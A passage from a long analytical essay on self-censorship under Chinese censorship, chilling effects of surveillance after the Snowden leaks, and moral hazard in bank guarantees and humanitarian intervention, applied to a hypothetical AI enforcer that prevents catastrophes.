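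The same pressure affected smaller publishers. In *Scholars under Siege*, a collection by Link, Madsen and colleagues (2002), Yongming Zhou wrote that editors of websites for intellectual discussion had no clear regulations on what they could post, so they had to judge each article themselves. The sites still carried work by dissidents that the printed press could not publish.

It is harder to tell how much the companies delete beyond what officials want. King and colleagues recorded which posts disappeared but not what officials had ordered, so their figures cannot show which deletions went beyond those orders. The 1,382 sites they studied answered to different local authorities and censored in different ways. A post that one site deleted might well have survived on another, and its writer could not tell whether the government or a nervous employee had objected.

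Foreign companies had no duty to censor anyone, but many wanted access to the Chinese market. After Li Shaomin was arrested, some of his former colleagues at AT&T, where he had worked for seven years, asked the company to join the effort to free him. AT&T replied that it did not think it appropriate to take an active role in publicizing the matter. When Chinese officials complained about an investment firm's negative report on a state oil company, two of the firm's executives flew to Beijing to apologize and took the report's unhappy author with them.

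The lawyer Gordon Chang, who wrote a book predicting China's collapse, assumed that no major law firm would hire him afterwards. He said he would not ask lawyers he knew, to spare them from having to refuse. Though he had openly defied the taboo, he still made allowances for other people's fear of it. If an enforcer of last resort held laboratory suppliers responsible for what their customers did, suppliers might similarly turn away lawful orders, and customers might stop placing them.

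### Scholars who had never been in trouble

*Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) provided the first systematic figures on how such pressure affects academics abroad. In 2018, Greitens and Truex invited 1,967 social scientists who studied China from outside the mainland to take a survey, and 562 completed it. Most worked in the United States. About 9% said that Chinese authorities had questioned them in the previous ten years, often politely calling it an invitation to tea. Of those who used archives, 26% had been refused access, and about 5% of the foreign citizens had had trouble getting a visa.

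Most respondents (57%) reported no repressive experience, yet 67% considered their research at least somewhat sensitive, so at least 24% of the sample thought their work sensitive without reporting any such experience. Similarly, 68% had never received a direct indication from the government that their work was sensitive, so at least 35% reached that view without one. Greitens and Truex did not conclude that these scholars were wrong. Someone who studies Xinjiang, where security is especially tight, can recognize the risk without an official explaining it.

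About 70% of respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field, but this was a judgment about colleagues, and many insisted that they did not censor themselves. The questions about respondents' own behavior are more informative. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked China scholars in Japan similar questions in March 2025 for *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*.

| | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
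|---|---|---|
| Complete responses | 562 | 362 |
| Response rate | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Described a project in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Made a project less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Gave up a project because it was sensitive | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The lower Japanese figures do not show that China had become more tolerant. About half of the Japanese sample worked in history, literature or philosophy, and some of them studied ancient or medieval China. The first survey may also have attracted people who had a bad experience to report, since fewer than a third of those invited took part.

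Not all of this caution was overcompliance. Some scholars described a project vaguely while in China and then published exactly what they had found. Others held back to protect the people they interviewed, who could not leave the country if something went wrong. Scholars had reason to worry about others, since Chinese authorities had contacted colleagues or friends of 12% of respondents in the 2018 survey about the respondents' work. The clearest loss is the projects that 15.5% of respondents gave up, although some of those might also have put informants at risk.

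Occasional difficulty with a visa could restrain a scholar more than a long-term ban from China, because it left the hope of returning. Greitens and Truex suggested that a scholar under such a ban might feel free to criticize China, having nothing left to lose.

Ito and colleagues also asked about well-publicized cases in which China had detained scholars who worked in Japan. Few respondents had met serious coercion themselves, but 32% said the cases had affected their choice of topic at least somewhat, and 29% said the same of their methods. These results are consistent with the idea that stories about a few people restrain many. However, the detentions were real, and a researcher who switched from interviews to documents after hearing about them may have judged the danger correctly.

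Of the respondents who supervised graduate students, 43.2% had advised them to take political sensitivity into account or to reconsider a topic. Even in literature, where scholars reported little interference, the figure was 24.1%. A student who takes such advice may never come to any Chinese official's attention, and the dissertation they would have written goes unwritten without anyone having to cancel a project.

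Truex writes in *Researching China in Hard Times* that sustained fieldwork in mainland China became nearly impossible after 2020. He thinks researchers will have to consider working in Hong Kong, in Taiwan or among Chinese communities abroad. But Beijing imposed a broad national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, and the newspaper *Apple Daily* closed a year later, after police had arrested its executives and frozen its assets. The closure is evidence of direct coercion, but it does not show how much other editors in the city censored themselves.

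### A limit that may be clearer than it looks

Link attributed much of the restraint to vagueness, but the censors may have been following a fairly definite rule. In the first half of 2011, King and colleagues automatically downloaded social media posts before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, collected about 3.7 million posts, and analyzed a random sample of 127,283.

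Censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together outside the government's control. Scathing criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to disappear. When such an event set off a burst of posts, censors removed a share that averaged 27 percentage points higher than at other times. For bursts about government policies and other news, the share was slightly lower than usual. Censors removed about 80% of posts about such collective events, whether the posts attacked or supported the government, compared with about 10% of posts on other topics. For example, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes how posts about Ai Weiwei and deletions both rose sharply after the police arrested him on April 3, 2011.

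If that was the rule, someone who avoided all criticism of officials online was holding back far more than necessary. Link had noticed a similar pattern in what the party punished offline. The party encouraged *qigong* breathing exercises in the 1980s as a source of national pride, and repressed them only after some of their teachers built organizations it did not control. His account of the party's aims is therefore compatible with the later data, but it is still disputed whether ordinary people could have known where the limit was.

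King and colleagues needed millions of posts to find the pattern in what censors deleted, and ordinary writers had no such record. The study also covered only what people had dared to write, so it missed anyone who had already stopped writing about politics. Losing a post is a minor penalty, and the results don't show what might lead the police to visit the author. If an enforcer of last resort almost never intervened, people would have even fewer cases from which to infer its rule.

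Specialists disagree about what the censors wanted. In *China's Media Censorship* (2014), Qiuqing Tai analyzed 1,403 secret directives that Chinese media workers had leaked. In Tai's view, the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this view with the explanation based on collective action. If researchers with large datasets disagree about the limit, an editor could reasonably be unsure of it too.

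The directives are also evidence that vagueness is not a complete explanation, because they told the media explicitly what to leave out. One of Hassid's friends, a prominent journalist, had spent weeks on a story about a corrupt official when another newspaper published it first. The Central Publicity Department then banned any further stories on the subject. The order was clear, but it came too late to spare her the work. She was resigned to the loss and expected other chances to publish similar stories.

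Journalists also had financial reasons for caution. Much of their pay came from bonuses for published stories, so reporters soon earned less if censors often blocked their work. The party could also appoint and remove the top editors of most newspapers. In 2005 the new editor of *China Youth Daily* proposed tying bonuses to senior officials' reactions to each article. One of his editors attacked the proposal in an open letter that soon appeared online, and the newspaper never adopted the plan. Clearer rules about content would not have removed these incentives.

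Uncertainty also led some journalists to test the limit. They called this playing edge ball, after a table tennis shot that just touches the edge of the table and still counts. In *Media Politics in China* (2017), an interview in the Made in China Journal, the political scientist Maria Repnikova objected to accounts that describe only control and dramatic resistance. She said that journalists working within the system continue to investigate sensitive subjects that are partly permitted. Hassid found that the boldest reporters tended to be younger and better educated than average, and that they saw their job as serving the nation's development rather than the party.

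A comparison with Russia suggests that the form of the uncertainty matters. *Critical Journalists in China and Russia* reports that the Chinese state often signals its wishes in advance, while the Russian state sends occasional signals after publication that journalists can hardly predict. Chinese journalists respond by improvising cautiously, and Russian journalists combine open defiance with resigned self-censorship. But Hassid emphasized punishment after publication in China too, so the difference may be one of degree. The countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that predictability alone explains how their journalists behave.

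Chinese authorities had told 19.7% of the political science and law scholars in the survey from Japan that their research was sensitive. Scholars in these fields also changed their work more than most others did, while those in literature and philosophy reported fewer incidents and adjusted less. People mostly held back where they had more reason to expect a penalty, which suggests that vagueness alone did not cause the restraint. If it had, the Tang historian's reaction should have been common in every field. Vagueness probably spreads the fear of a real penalty to people who are in little danger, but these studies don't show how far, because none of them compares similar people under a vague and a clear version of the same prohibition.

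### Rewording for a democratic government

Elected governments can also make researchers careful about their wording. In early 2025 President Trump issued executive orders that promised to end federal censorship but also declared "diversity, equity, and inclusion" language and programs within the federal government illegal (*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, 2025). Scientists seeking federal grants then had a reason to describe the same projects in different words, as nearly half of Greitens and Truex's respondents had done in China. Because such rewording may leave the research unchanged, a decline in the use of certain words in grant applications would be weak evidence that anyone had dropped a study.

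*U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think* (2025) argues that American academics are freer than they suppose, although it judges the threats to them, from both left and right, to be by some measures as great as those of the McCarthy era or greater. Ordinary career pressures can also influence research more than a foreign government does. In a survey by Greitens and Truex, 20% of respondents rated political pressure from China as very important in affecting their research and publications, compared with 35% for funding and 41% for the demands of their discipline, such as getting tenure.

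An authority can therefore influence what people write by controlling something they want, such as a grant or access to a market, even if it cannot imprison them. But independent courts can make officials account for themselves, which makes it much harder to sustain threats against a scholar's family or an arrest without a proper explanation. When Li Shaomin asked his captors why they had arrested him, they told him he already knew. Daniel Bernstein sued, and got American officials to concede that his encryption paper needed no license.

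## What people stop doing when they know they are watched

Chinese writers had reason to be cautious because they could not tell exactly what the party prohibited, and because officials might be reading whatever they wrote. The chance of being watched can matter even where the rules are clear. In the late 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon, with a ring of cells around an inspector's tower. The inspector could see into every cell without being seen. Since the prisoners never knew whether he was looking, Bentham expected them to behave as if he always were.

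The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the design famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that prisoners who know that someone may be watching begin to discipline themselves, so the guards seldom need force and the tower could be empty. He thought schools, factories and hospitals worked similarly. This goes further than Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, in which officials predicted what the public would do and acted accordingly, because Foucault's prisoners may keep policing themselves when they have nothing left to fear.

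Researchers got a chance to test such claims on June 6, 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described PRISM, a program that gave the NSA data from Microsoft, Google and seven other technology companies. The surveillance had been going on for years and no law changed that day, but many people now knew about it. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, about 87% of American adults said they had heard about the surveillance.

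### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security listed as terrorism keywords for monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb", "nuclear enrichment" and "suicide attack". The articles were legal to read. They drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014, and average monthly views were about 19% lower after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance than before.

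An average cannot distinguish a sudden fall from a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted the equation

views = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dP*,

where *t* is the number of months since the start of the data, *D* is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and *P* is the number of months since the revelations. The number *b* gives the trend before June 2013, *c* the sudden change at that point, and *d* any change in the trend from then on.

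Across all 48 articles, views immediately fell by more than 30%, but the trend did not change significantly. Penney then removed the article on Hamas. It drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month, but about 930,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza. Without it, views immediately fell by just under 25%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a decline of about 26,000 a month. The decline continued until the data ended in August 2014, and Penney thought it might be permanent.

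Removing the Hamas article was reasonable, since two wars would otherwise have distorted the trend. But the article drew more than a million views in one month, a year after the revelations. This suggests that people still looked up a militant group when they had a strong reason to be interested, so surveillance may mainly discourage more casual curiosity.

Some of the fall was unrelated to terrorism, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that June. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles on the subjects that 415 internet users rated most sensitive with 23 articles on domestic security, including the one on the Department of Homeland Security. The terrorism articles lost 26% of their views and the security articles 19%, a gap of 7 percentage points. After a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last,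 the losses were 25% and 7%, a gap of 18 points. Penney described the security articles' 19% loss as statistically insignificant, although it is significant in the paper's own table. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, hardly changed.

The change in trends is better evidence than the sudden fall. The terrorism articles had been gaining about 26,000 views a month and then began to lose about 12,000 a month, while the trend for the security articles did not change significantly. But the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, and that interest would have subsided anyway. Wikipedia's figures also don't show which countries the readers lived in, or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

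### Searches in eleven countries

A second study, Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), used weekly Google search volumes from 2013 for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's own list of the year's most popular searches, and young people in Massachusetts whom the researchers asked for embarrassing ones. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a friend. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 for trouble with the government, while "agriculture", also on the Homeland Security list, scored 1.05.

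Searches that raters thought might cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the revelations, relative to searches for less sensitive terms. On Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100, they fell 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend also fell, but only outside the United States. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in June 2012 and found no effect, so an ordinary summer lull cannot explain the result.

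When the comparison is limited to the five weeks on either side of the revelations, the American effect is nearly as large as over the whole year, and the foreign effect is somewhat smaller. The full-year estimate averages the seven months after the revelations, so it does not show whether the effect was fading by December.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study found that American searches fell by about 5%, according to Tucker's summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, described reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. That description would also be fair if the fall were 10%. Some people may have moved their sensitive searches to DuckDuckGo,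 a search engine that advertises its privacy, but its traffic was still only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013.

### What the news did, and how long it lasted

People search for what is in the news, so the coverage of Snowden could have changed searches without frightening anyone. Marthews and Tucker tried to rule this out by adding to their model the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country each week. Their estimates stayed the same to three decimal places, but they had to, because the number was the same for every search term in a given country and week. It therefore could not explain why sensitive terms fell more than others. A useful check would have counted the news stories about each subject, such as bombs or epidemics.

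The effect may also have been brief. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* used data from Bing and several other sources to follow American web users until January 2014. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% after the revelations but were back to normal or lower by the second week. Use of the anonymous browsing system Tor rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks. The birth of Prince George that July attracted far more searches than PRISM. News organizations kept covering the surveillance long after the public had lost interest.

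These results measure whether people sought more privacy, so they don't directly contradict the other two studies. Someone who avoids reading about dirty bombs doesn't need Tor to hide what they read. But the results do make a permanent effect harder to believe. If most people had stopped thinking about surveillance by August 2013, they are unlikely to have avoided Wikipedia articles a year later because they feared it. Foucault might have replied that avoiding them had become a habit, but we can't tell from page views whether people had formed a habit or lost interest in terrorism.

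Asking people directly is not much more reliable. In the 2015 Pew survey, 13% of the Americans who had heard of the programs said they now avoided certain terms online. Of the writers who answered a survey by the association PEN in late 2013, 28% said they had censored themselves. Such answers may exaggerate the effect, since people who care about surveillance are more likely to respond and may want to register a protest. They can also understate it. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed that the government was monitoring them online, yet 89.1% reported no change in their behavior. They may not have changed, may have adjusted without noticing, or may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they had something to be careful about.

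American judges have been skeptical of such claims too. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against people who argued that the Army's collection of information on civilians discouraged free speech, holding that a subjective "chill" was no substitute for a specific harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided about three months before the Snowden leaks, it called the costs people bore to avoid surveillance self-inflicted. By this reasoning, someone who gives up lawful research because the government may be watching has no case, since the government has done nothing to that person. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, suggest that the newer studies may help such plaintiffs get their cases heard.

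### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Reading is private, so people can put it off without anyone noticing. Speaking up is riskier because friends and colleagues hear it too. Spiral of silence theory holds that people who think their opinion is unpopular tend to keep quiet, which makes it seem even less popular and silences others. *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) tested whether thinking about government surveillance strengthens this tendency.

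Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and asked whether they would be willing to express their views on the subject. Some participants received a subtle reminder of surveillance in the online survey. People who supported surveillance became more willing to speak when they thought most others agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Together these two groups made up most of the sample.

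It seems odd that supporters of surveillance were the ones who fell silent, since they presumably trusted the government more than its opponents did. A wish to fit in explains this better than fear of punishment does, because people who accept that the government should watch for troublemakers may not want to look like troublemakers themselves. In 2016 Penney described chilling effects as a force for conformity, and later developed this into a theory that people who feel watched, and are unsure how to behave, follow what they take to be the social norm. The experiment fits that theory, but it was small and measured only what people said they would do about an invented post.

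### Neighbors who informed in East Germany

Online surveillance puts mild pressure on most people because it singles nobody out. Marthews and Tucker write that a driver may panic at the sight of a police car by the road yet care little about a program that collects everyone's data. They also compare online surveillance with East Germany, which watched its people closely and at great expense but kept files on only a little more than a third of them.

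The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited ordinary people to inform on their neighbors and colleagues, and it had many more informers in some places than in others. Simply comparing these places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or poor. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing neighboring counties on either side of a Stasi district border. Such counties could have much the same economy and history but different numbers of informers, because the Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited.

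After reunification in 1990, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed. The 2016 version of *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* also found that more people moved away from these counties throughout the 1990s and 2000s. These effects lasted many years after the Stasi was gone, as Foucault's account would lead one to expect.

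Punishment and betrayal are a simpler explanation for the loss of trust than self-discipline. Informers' reports could end people's careers or send them to prison, so a heavily watched county also suffered more punishment. From 1992 East Germans could read their own files, and some found that a friend had been reporting on them. It was reasonable for them to trust people less after that. The border comparison is good evidence that a dense network of informers did lasting damage, but it cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effects of punishment and betrayal. A system of sensors that never recruited anyone's neighbor might do much less harm to trust.

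### Watching under a clear rule

Bentham's prisoners knew the rules and were unsure only whether anyone was looking. A Chinese editor knew that officials read the newspaper but often not what they would object to. To see how the two kinds of uncertainty combine, suppose that someone is considering a lawful act. Let *s* be the chance that the authority sees it, *m* the chance that the authority then mistakes it for a violation, *H* the harm that would follow, and *e* the discomfort of having someone see it at all. The expected cost of the act is

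*s*(*mH* + *e*).

A vague rule raises *m*, and surveillance raises *s*. Because the two multiply, a vague rule adds little fear of punishment where nobody is watching, and surveillance adds little where the rule is clear and the authority is accurate. If a biologist thinks the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, going from no surveillance to complete surveillance adds only a thousandth of *H*. If the chance is 1 in 10, it adds a hundred times as much. Clearer rules do not reduce *e*, however. To the extent that people hold back because they dislike an audience, as Penney's theory of conformity suggests, they will do so even when they know their conduct is permitted.

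There are signs of both effects in the Google study. In the United States, people cut back only on searches that might get them in trouble with the government, which suggests fear of a mistake. Abroad, people also cut back on searches that might embarrass them in front of friends, although the NSA had no obvious interest in those. Marthews and Tucker thought this might be an instinctive reaction to learning that searches were not private, but warned that ten foreign countries were too few to establish why responses differed.

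The June 2013 revelations are an imperfect test of how people behave when they are watched under a clear rule. Reading about dirty bombs was lawful before and after them, but the government did not publish what would make it suspicious of a reader. Penney asked raters how likely they would be to avoid each of 48 subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 out of 5, slightly below the middle of the scale. They were not very worried, but they could not be certain that a lawful search would be harmless.

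PRISM had a limited purpose on paper. It rested on a foreign intelligence law, and officials defended it largely as protection against terrorism. But the public had not understood that this law let the government obtain data in bulk, including Americans' searches, so the leaks gave people reason to doubt the limits they had heard about. People may behave differently under surveillance whose limits they trust, but none of these studies compared the two situations.

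The closest evidence is the pattern of topics people avoided. People kept reading articles about bridges and ports, and Americans kept searching for things that might embarrass them in front of friends. Even people with reason to distrust the program seem to have been cautious mostly about subjects they associated with its purpose, but on those subjects they avoided lawful reading. If an AI enforcer watched only for mass-casualty attacks, most people might hardly change their behavior, but a virologist would be in much the same position as a Wikipedia reader curious about dirty bombs.

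## Risks taken because a rescuer stands ready

An authority that makes some people too careful can make others too bold. Simple arithmetic shows how this moral hazard arises.

Suppose a bank can finance a venture that has a 90% chance of earning €20 million and a 10% chance of losing €300 million. The bank's average result, in millions, would be

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12,

so it turns the venture down. Now the government promises to cover any loss beyond €50 million. The average becomes

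0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13,

and the bank goes ahead. The venture is as bad as before, but taxpayers now bear an average loss of €25 million so that the bank can gain €13 million. The bank doesn't even have to be sure of the rescue. If it thinks the government will keep its promise with probability *r*, its average result is −12 + 25*r*, which is positive once *r* is above 48%.

### German banks with and without a guarantee

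Until 2001 a public guarantee protected the creditors of Germany's savings banks, which belong to local governments and lend mostly to households and small firms. Commercial banks complained that the guarantee was unfair competition, and the European Union took the matter to court. A decision on July 17, 2001 ended the guarantee, although new debts could still qualify for it until July 2005.

In theory, a guarantee can push a bank's risk-taking in either direction. Creditors who are sure of being repaid have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money. But a guarantee also lets the bank borrow cheaply, which makes the bank more valuable and gives it more to lose by failing. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006 to find out which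 effect was stronger.

After the guarantee ended, the banks dropped some of their riskiest customers and became choosier about new ones. The average borrower's score on a standard measure of financial health rose by 7.7%. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and interest margins rose by 0.88 percentage points even though the borrowers were safer. German banks that never had the guarantee took more risk over the same period, so a general turn to caution cannot explain the change.

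The response was also stronger among savings banks that had lent to riskier customers before 2001. Gropp and colleagues take this as further evidence of moral hazard, but some of the difference would probably have appeared anyway, because banks that look unusually risky in one period tend to look more ordinary in the next. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* finds instead that savings banks took more risk after the same reform, once higher borrowing costs had made them less valuable. Detailed borrower records favor moral hazard as the explanation for the banks' business lending, but the disagreement between the studies is a reason not to treat the 7.7% as a general measure of the effect of guarantees.

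The savings banks also had regional funds for supporting members in trouble. Under reforms announced in December 2003, members would pay into these funds according to their risk, and the funds would grow, monitor members more closely and gain the power to restructure a failing one. The loss of the public guarantee prompted these reforms. The banks could have supervised one another more strictly before, but they had less reason to while the state backed them.

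Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, studied rescues rather than guarantees, using records of 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. They estimated how likely each bank was to be rescued if it needed it, based partly on local politics, since rescues were less common around state elections, for example. They then tested whether banks with better prospects of rescue got into trouble more often. Comparing rescued banks with others would have been useless, because every rescued bank was in trouble, whether through recklessness or bad luck.

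*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that banks took more risk when they expected to be rescued. Going from a low expectation of rescue to a high one raised a bank's probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. The method assumes that local politics affects rescues but not the banks' risk-taking. This is doubtful because local politicians often sat on the banks' supervisory boards and could have influenced lending too. However, the effect remained after excluding the savings banks, which local governments own.

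### Rebels who expected help

Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that the prospect of foreign rescue has led some rebels to take greater risks and others to provoke retaliation in order to bring in outside help. Car insurance similarly leads some owners to park carelessly and a few to arrange the theft of a car worth less than the policy pays. Governments that massacre a minority are often retaliating for a rebellion by some of its members. After the Cold War, outside powers became more willing to intervene, which made rebellion look less dangerous and more likely to succeed. But help usually came too late to protect civilians, so in some cases the promise of rescue led to killing that would not otherwise have happened.

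Kuperman's two main cases are Bosnia and Kosovo, and he interviewed at least a dozen leaders in each. Bosnia was a Yugoslav republic of Muslims, Serbs and Croats. In early 1992 its Muslim leaders twice accepted and twice abandoned a European plan to divide it into ethnic cantons before independence. That March they declared independence as a single state, although they knew they could not hold off the Serb forces. Nearly all the officials he interviewed had believed that foreign governments would defend Bosnia once they recognized it. The officials expected several thousand deaths, but about 100,000 people died in three and a half years of war. In 1995 the Muslim leaders accepted a division much like the one they had rejected.

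The timing of Bosnia's secession fits his argument. Serb forces were busy in Croatia in 1991, but Bosnia did not secede then because other countries were not yet willing to recognize it. Once the United States and the European Community promised recognition, Bosnia's leaders went ahead before finishing their military preparations.

The Albanians of Kosovo, a Serbian province where they were the large majority, had suffered much worse treatment than Bosnia's Muslims but kept to nonviolence for most of the 1990s. In early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full-scale rebellion. Its attacks were meant to provoke the Serbs into reprisals that would bring in the West. Emrush Xhemajli, one of the KLA's founders, told Kuperman that the attacks were not expected to have any military value. NATO started bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Serb and Yugoslav forces then expelled about 850,000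 Albanians and killed about 10,000. The government in Belgrade gave in after 11 weeks of bombing, and the rebels told Kuperman they had no regrets.

The evidence from Kosovo is stronger than the evidence from Bosnia. A press report in 1993 described much the same plan that the Kosovo rebels later described in interviews, almost five years before they carried it out. This matters because the interviews took place after the rebels had won, when they had reason to present their success as planned. In Bosnia, most of the leaders said they would have seceded even if they had known how the war would go, though only after acquiring more weapons and foreign support. Kuperman thinks this shows how much they had relied on rescue. It could equally mean that they wanted independence enough to fight for it without much hope of rescue. They also had different reasons for rejecting the cantons. One faction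 hoped to win the whole republic, and another feared that Serbia and Croatia would use the cantons to partition Bosnia.

### Whether rescue makes war more likely

If a government also expects foreigners to help the rebels, it can avoid a fight by offering the rebels better terms. The political scientist Cetinyan argued on these grounds that expected intervention should mainly change the terms of a settlement, not the chance of war, as Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) recount in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*.

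In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) modeled bargaining and intervention together and found that the harm Kuperman describes shrinks if the intervener is fairly neutral and decision makers face other penalties. A neutral intervener stops the killing without giving the rebels a victory, so they gain little by provoking a massacre. Kydd and Straus concluded that, under suitable institutions, a stronger commitment to intervene would reduce atrocities overall.

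Meirowitz and colleagues are less hopeful. In their model, a challenger secretly decides whether to arm before its opponent makes an offer. If outsiders make war less destructive whatever the challenger does, arming becomes more attractive and war more likely. Yet they also find that backing the challenger can promote peace if the help complements its own efforts, which is in tension with Kydd and Straus's case for neutrality. Both results depend on assumptions about who can arm and who knows what. The models show that the form of the help matters, but they are not evidence of what rebels were actually thinking.

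Other critics doubt that insurance is the right comparison. Jon Western, who wrote the chapter "Illusions of Moral Hazard" in Crawford and Kuperman's *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention*, disputes the claim that most victims of mass killing had provoked it. Bílková argues in *Some Caution, Please* that the concept of moral hazard should take account of how likely genocidal violence is. This is fair, because a group that expects a massacre whatever it does is not gambling when it takes up arms. Kuperman looked for that motive, but only two of the Bosnian officials he interviewed said their people would have suffered violence even if they had stayed in Yugoslavia.

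Broader evidence is mixed. Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth (2017) present statistical evidence in *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War* that outside intervention contributes to the escalation of conflicts, though they do not study only humanitarian rescue. Cunningham (2016) argues in *Preventing Civil War* that the prospect of intervention can deter civil wars. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on which side outsiders are likely to take. Kosovo is good evidence that some rebels have gambled on rescue, but nobody has shown that most do. In 1995, by one count that Kuperman cites, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were in serious armed rebellion.

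### Under an enforcer that prevents catastrophe

NATO reached Kosovo too late to prevent the expulsions, whereas a superintelligent enforcer might stop an attack before it began. In the bank example, the government's promise only moved €250 million of the loss onto taxpayers. If the promise had prevented that part of the loss, the venture would have been worthwhile for everyone. Similarly, some of the risks that countries took because they had a reliable enforcer would be worth taking. For example, a country that nobody can invade may reasonably spend less on tanks and more on hospitals.

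The trouble comes from losses the enforcer does not prevent, either because they are too small for its mandate or because it fails. Two countries that share a river may compromise over the water partly because a quarrel could lead to war. If war is impossible, the upstream country can take nearly all the water, and farmers downstream may lose their living even though the enforcer has no authority to step in. The downstream country might then stage an incident in the hope that the enforcer would turn on its neighbor, as the KLA did with NATO. This would be a poor strategy if the enforcer were neutral and hard to fool, but the farmers would still be without water.

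Weakened defenses do no harm until the enforcer fails. Kuperman points to Rwanda and to Srebrenica in Bosnia, where peacekeepers abandoned the people they were supposed to protect. He thinks such weak protection is worse than none because it persuades people to lower their guard. A dependable enforcer would be far more persuasive. After 50 years without a war or a major epidemic, a government might have no working army, few isolation wards and no diplomats who had ever managed a crisis. Some governments would keep a reserve, as Japan does with its option of building nuclear weapons, but a legislature would find it hard to keep paying for defenses that nobody had used in living memory.

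Taking risks in the expectation of rescue is the opposite error to overcompliance. The same government can make both errors, because its fear of the enforcer grows as it nears the limit, while its trust in being rescued stays the same. It may cancel an army exercise that could look like an invasion. But it bullies its neighbors over tariffs and lets its grain reserve run down, because nobody could mistake either for an invasion, so it fears no penalty and still has the enforcer's protection.

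### Making the protected party pay

Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In the bank example, the venture stops being attractive once the bank must bear at least €180 million of the possible €300 million loss. It also matters who inside the organization bears the consequences. Dam and Koetter found that supervisors reduced the effect of expected rescues when they acted against a bank's managers, for instance by limiting their responsibilities, and to a lesser extent when they imposed fines. Warnings had no effect. Only the result for fines held up under most other measures of risk, so the evidence for targeting managers is weaker.

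In Kosovo, civilians suffered most of the harm while the KLA's leaders gained power. An enforcer could avoid this by stopping a war and then penalizing the officials who had provoked it. But it would have to decide who was to blame, which might depend on years of disputes over water or tariffs that its mandate did not cover. If officials expected it to examine those disputes afterwards, they would have a new reason to guess what it wanted.

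Kuperman proposes that outsiders refuse to help armed rebels unless the government's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and that they spend heavily on getting governments to address the grievances of peaceful groups. Helping peaceful groups would correct a real injustice, since Western governments paid little attention to Kosovo during its years of nonviolence. Refusing to help armed rebels would work only if rebels believed the refusal. NATO officials said repeatedly that they would not become the KLA's air force, but the rebels correctly calculated that pictures of dead civilians would change the officials' minds.

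Bank regulators have the same difficulty. They would like banks to expect no rescue, but once a large bank is failing, letting it fail may cost more than saving it. Even refusing one rescue may not convince anyone that the next will be refused. Hett and Schmidt measured how closely the prices of American firms' debt reflected their risks during the 2008 financial crisis. This link, known as market discipline, weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after the government let Lehman Brothers fail. Investors may have concluded that the damage from Lehman's collapse would keep governments from allowing another.

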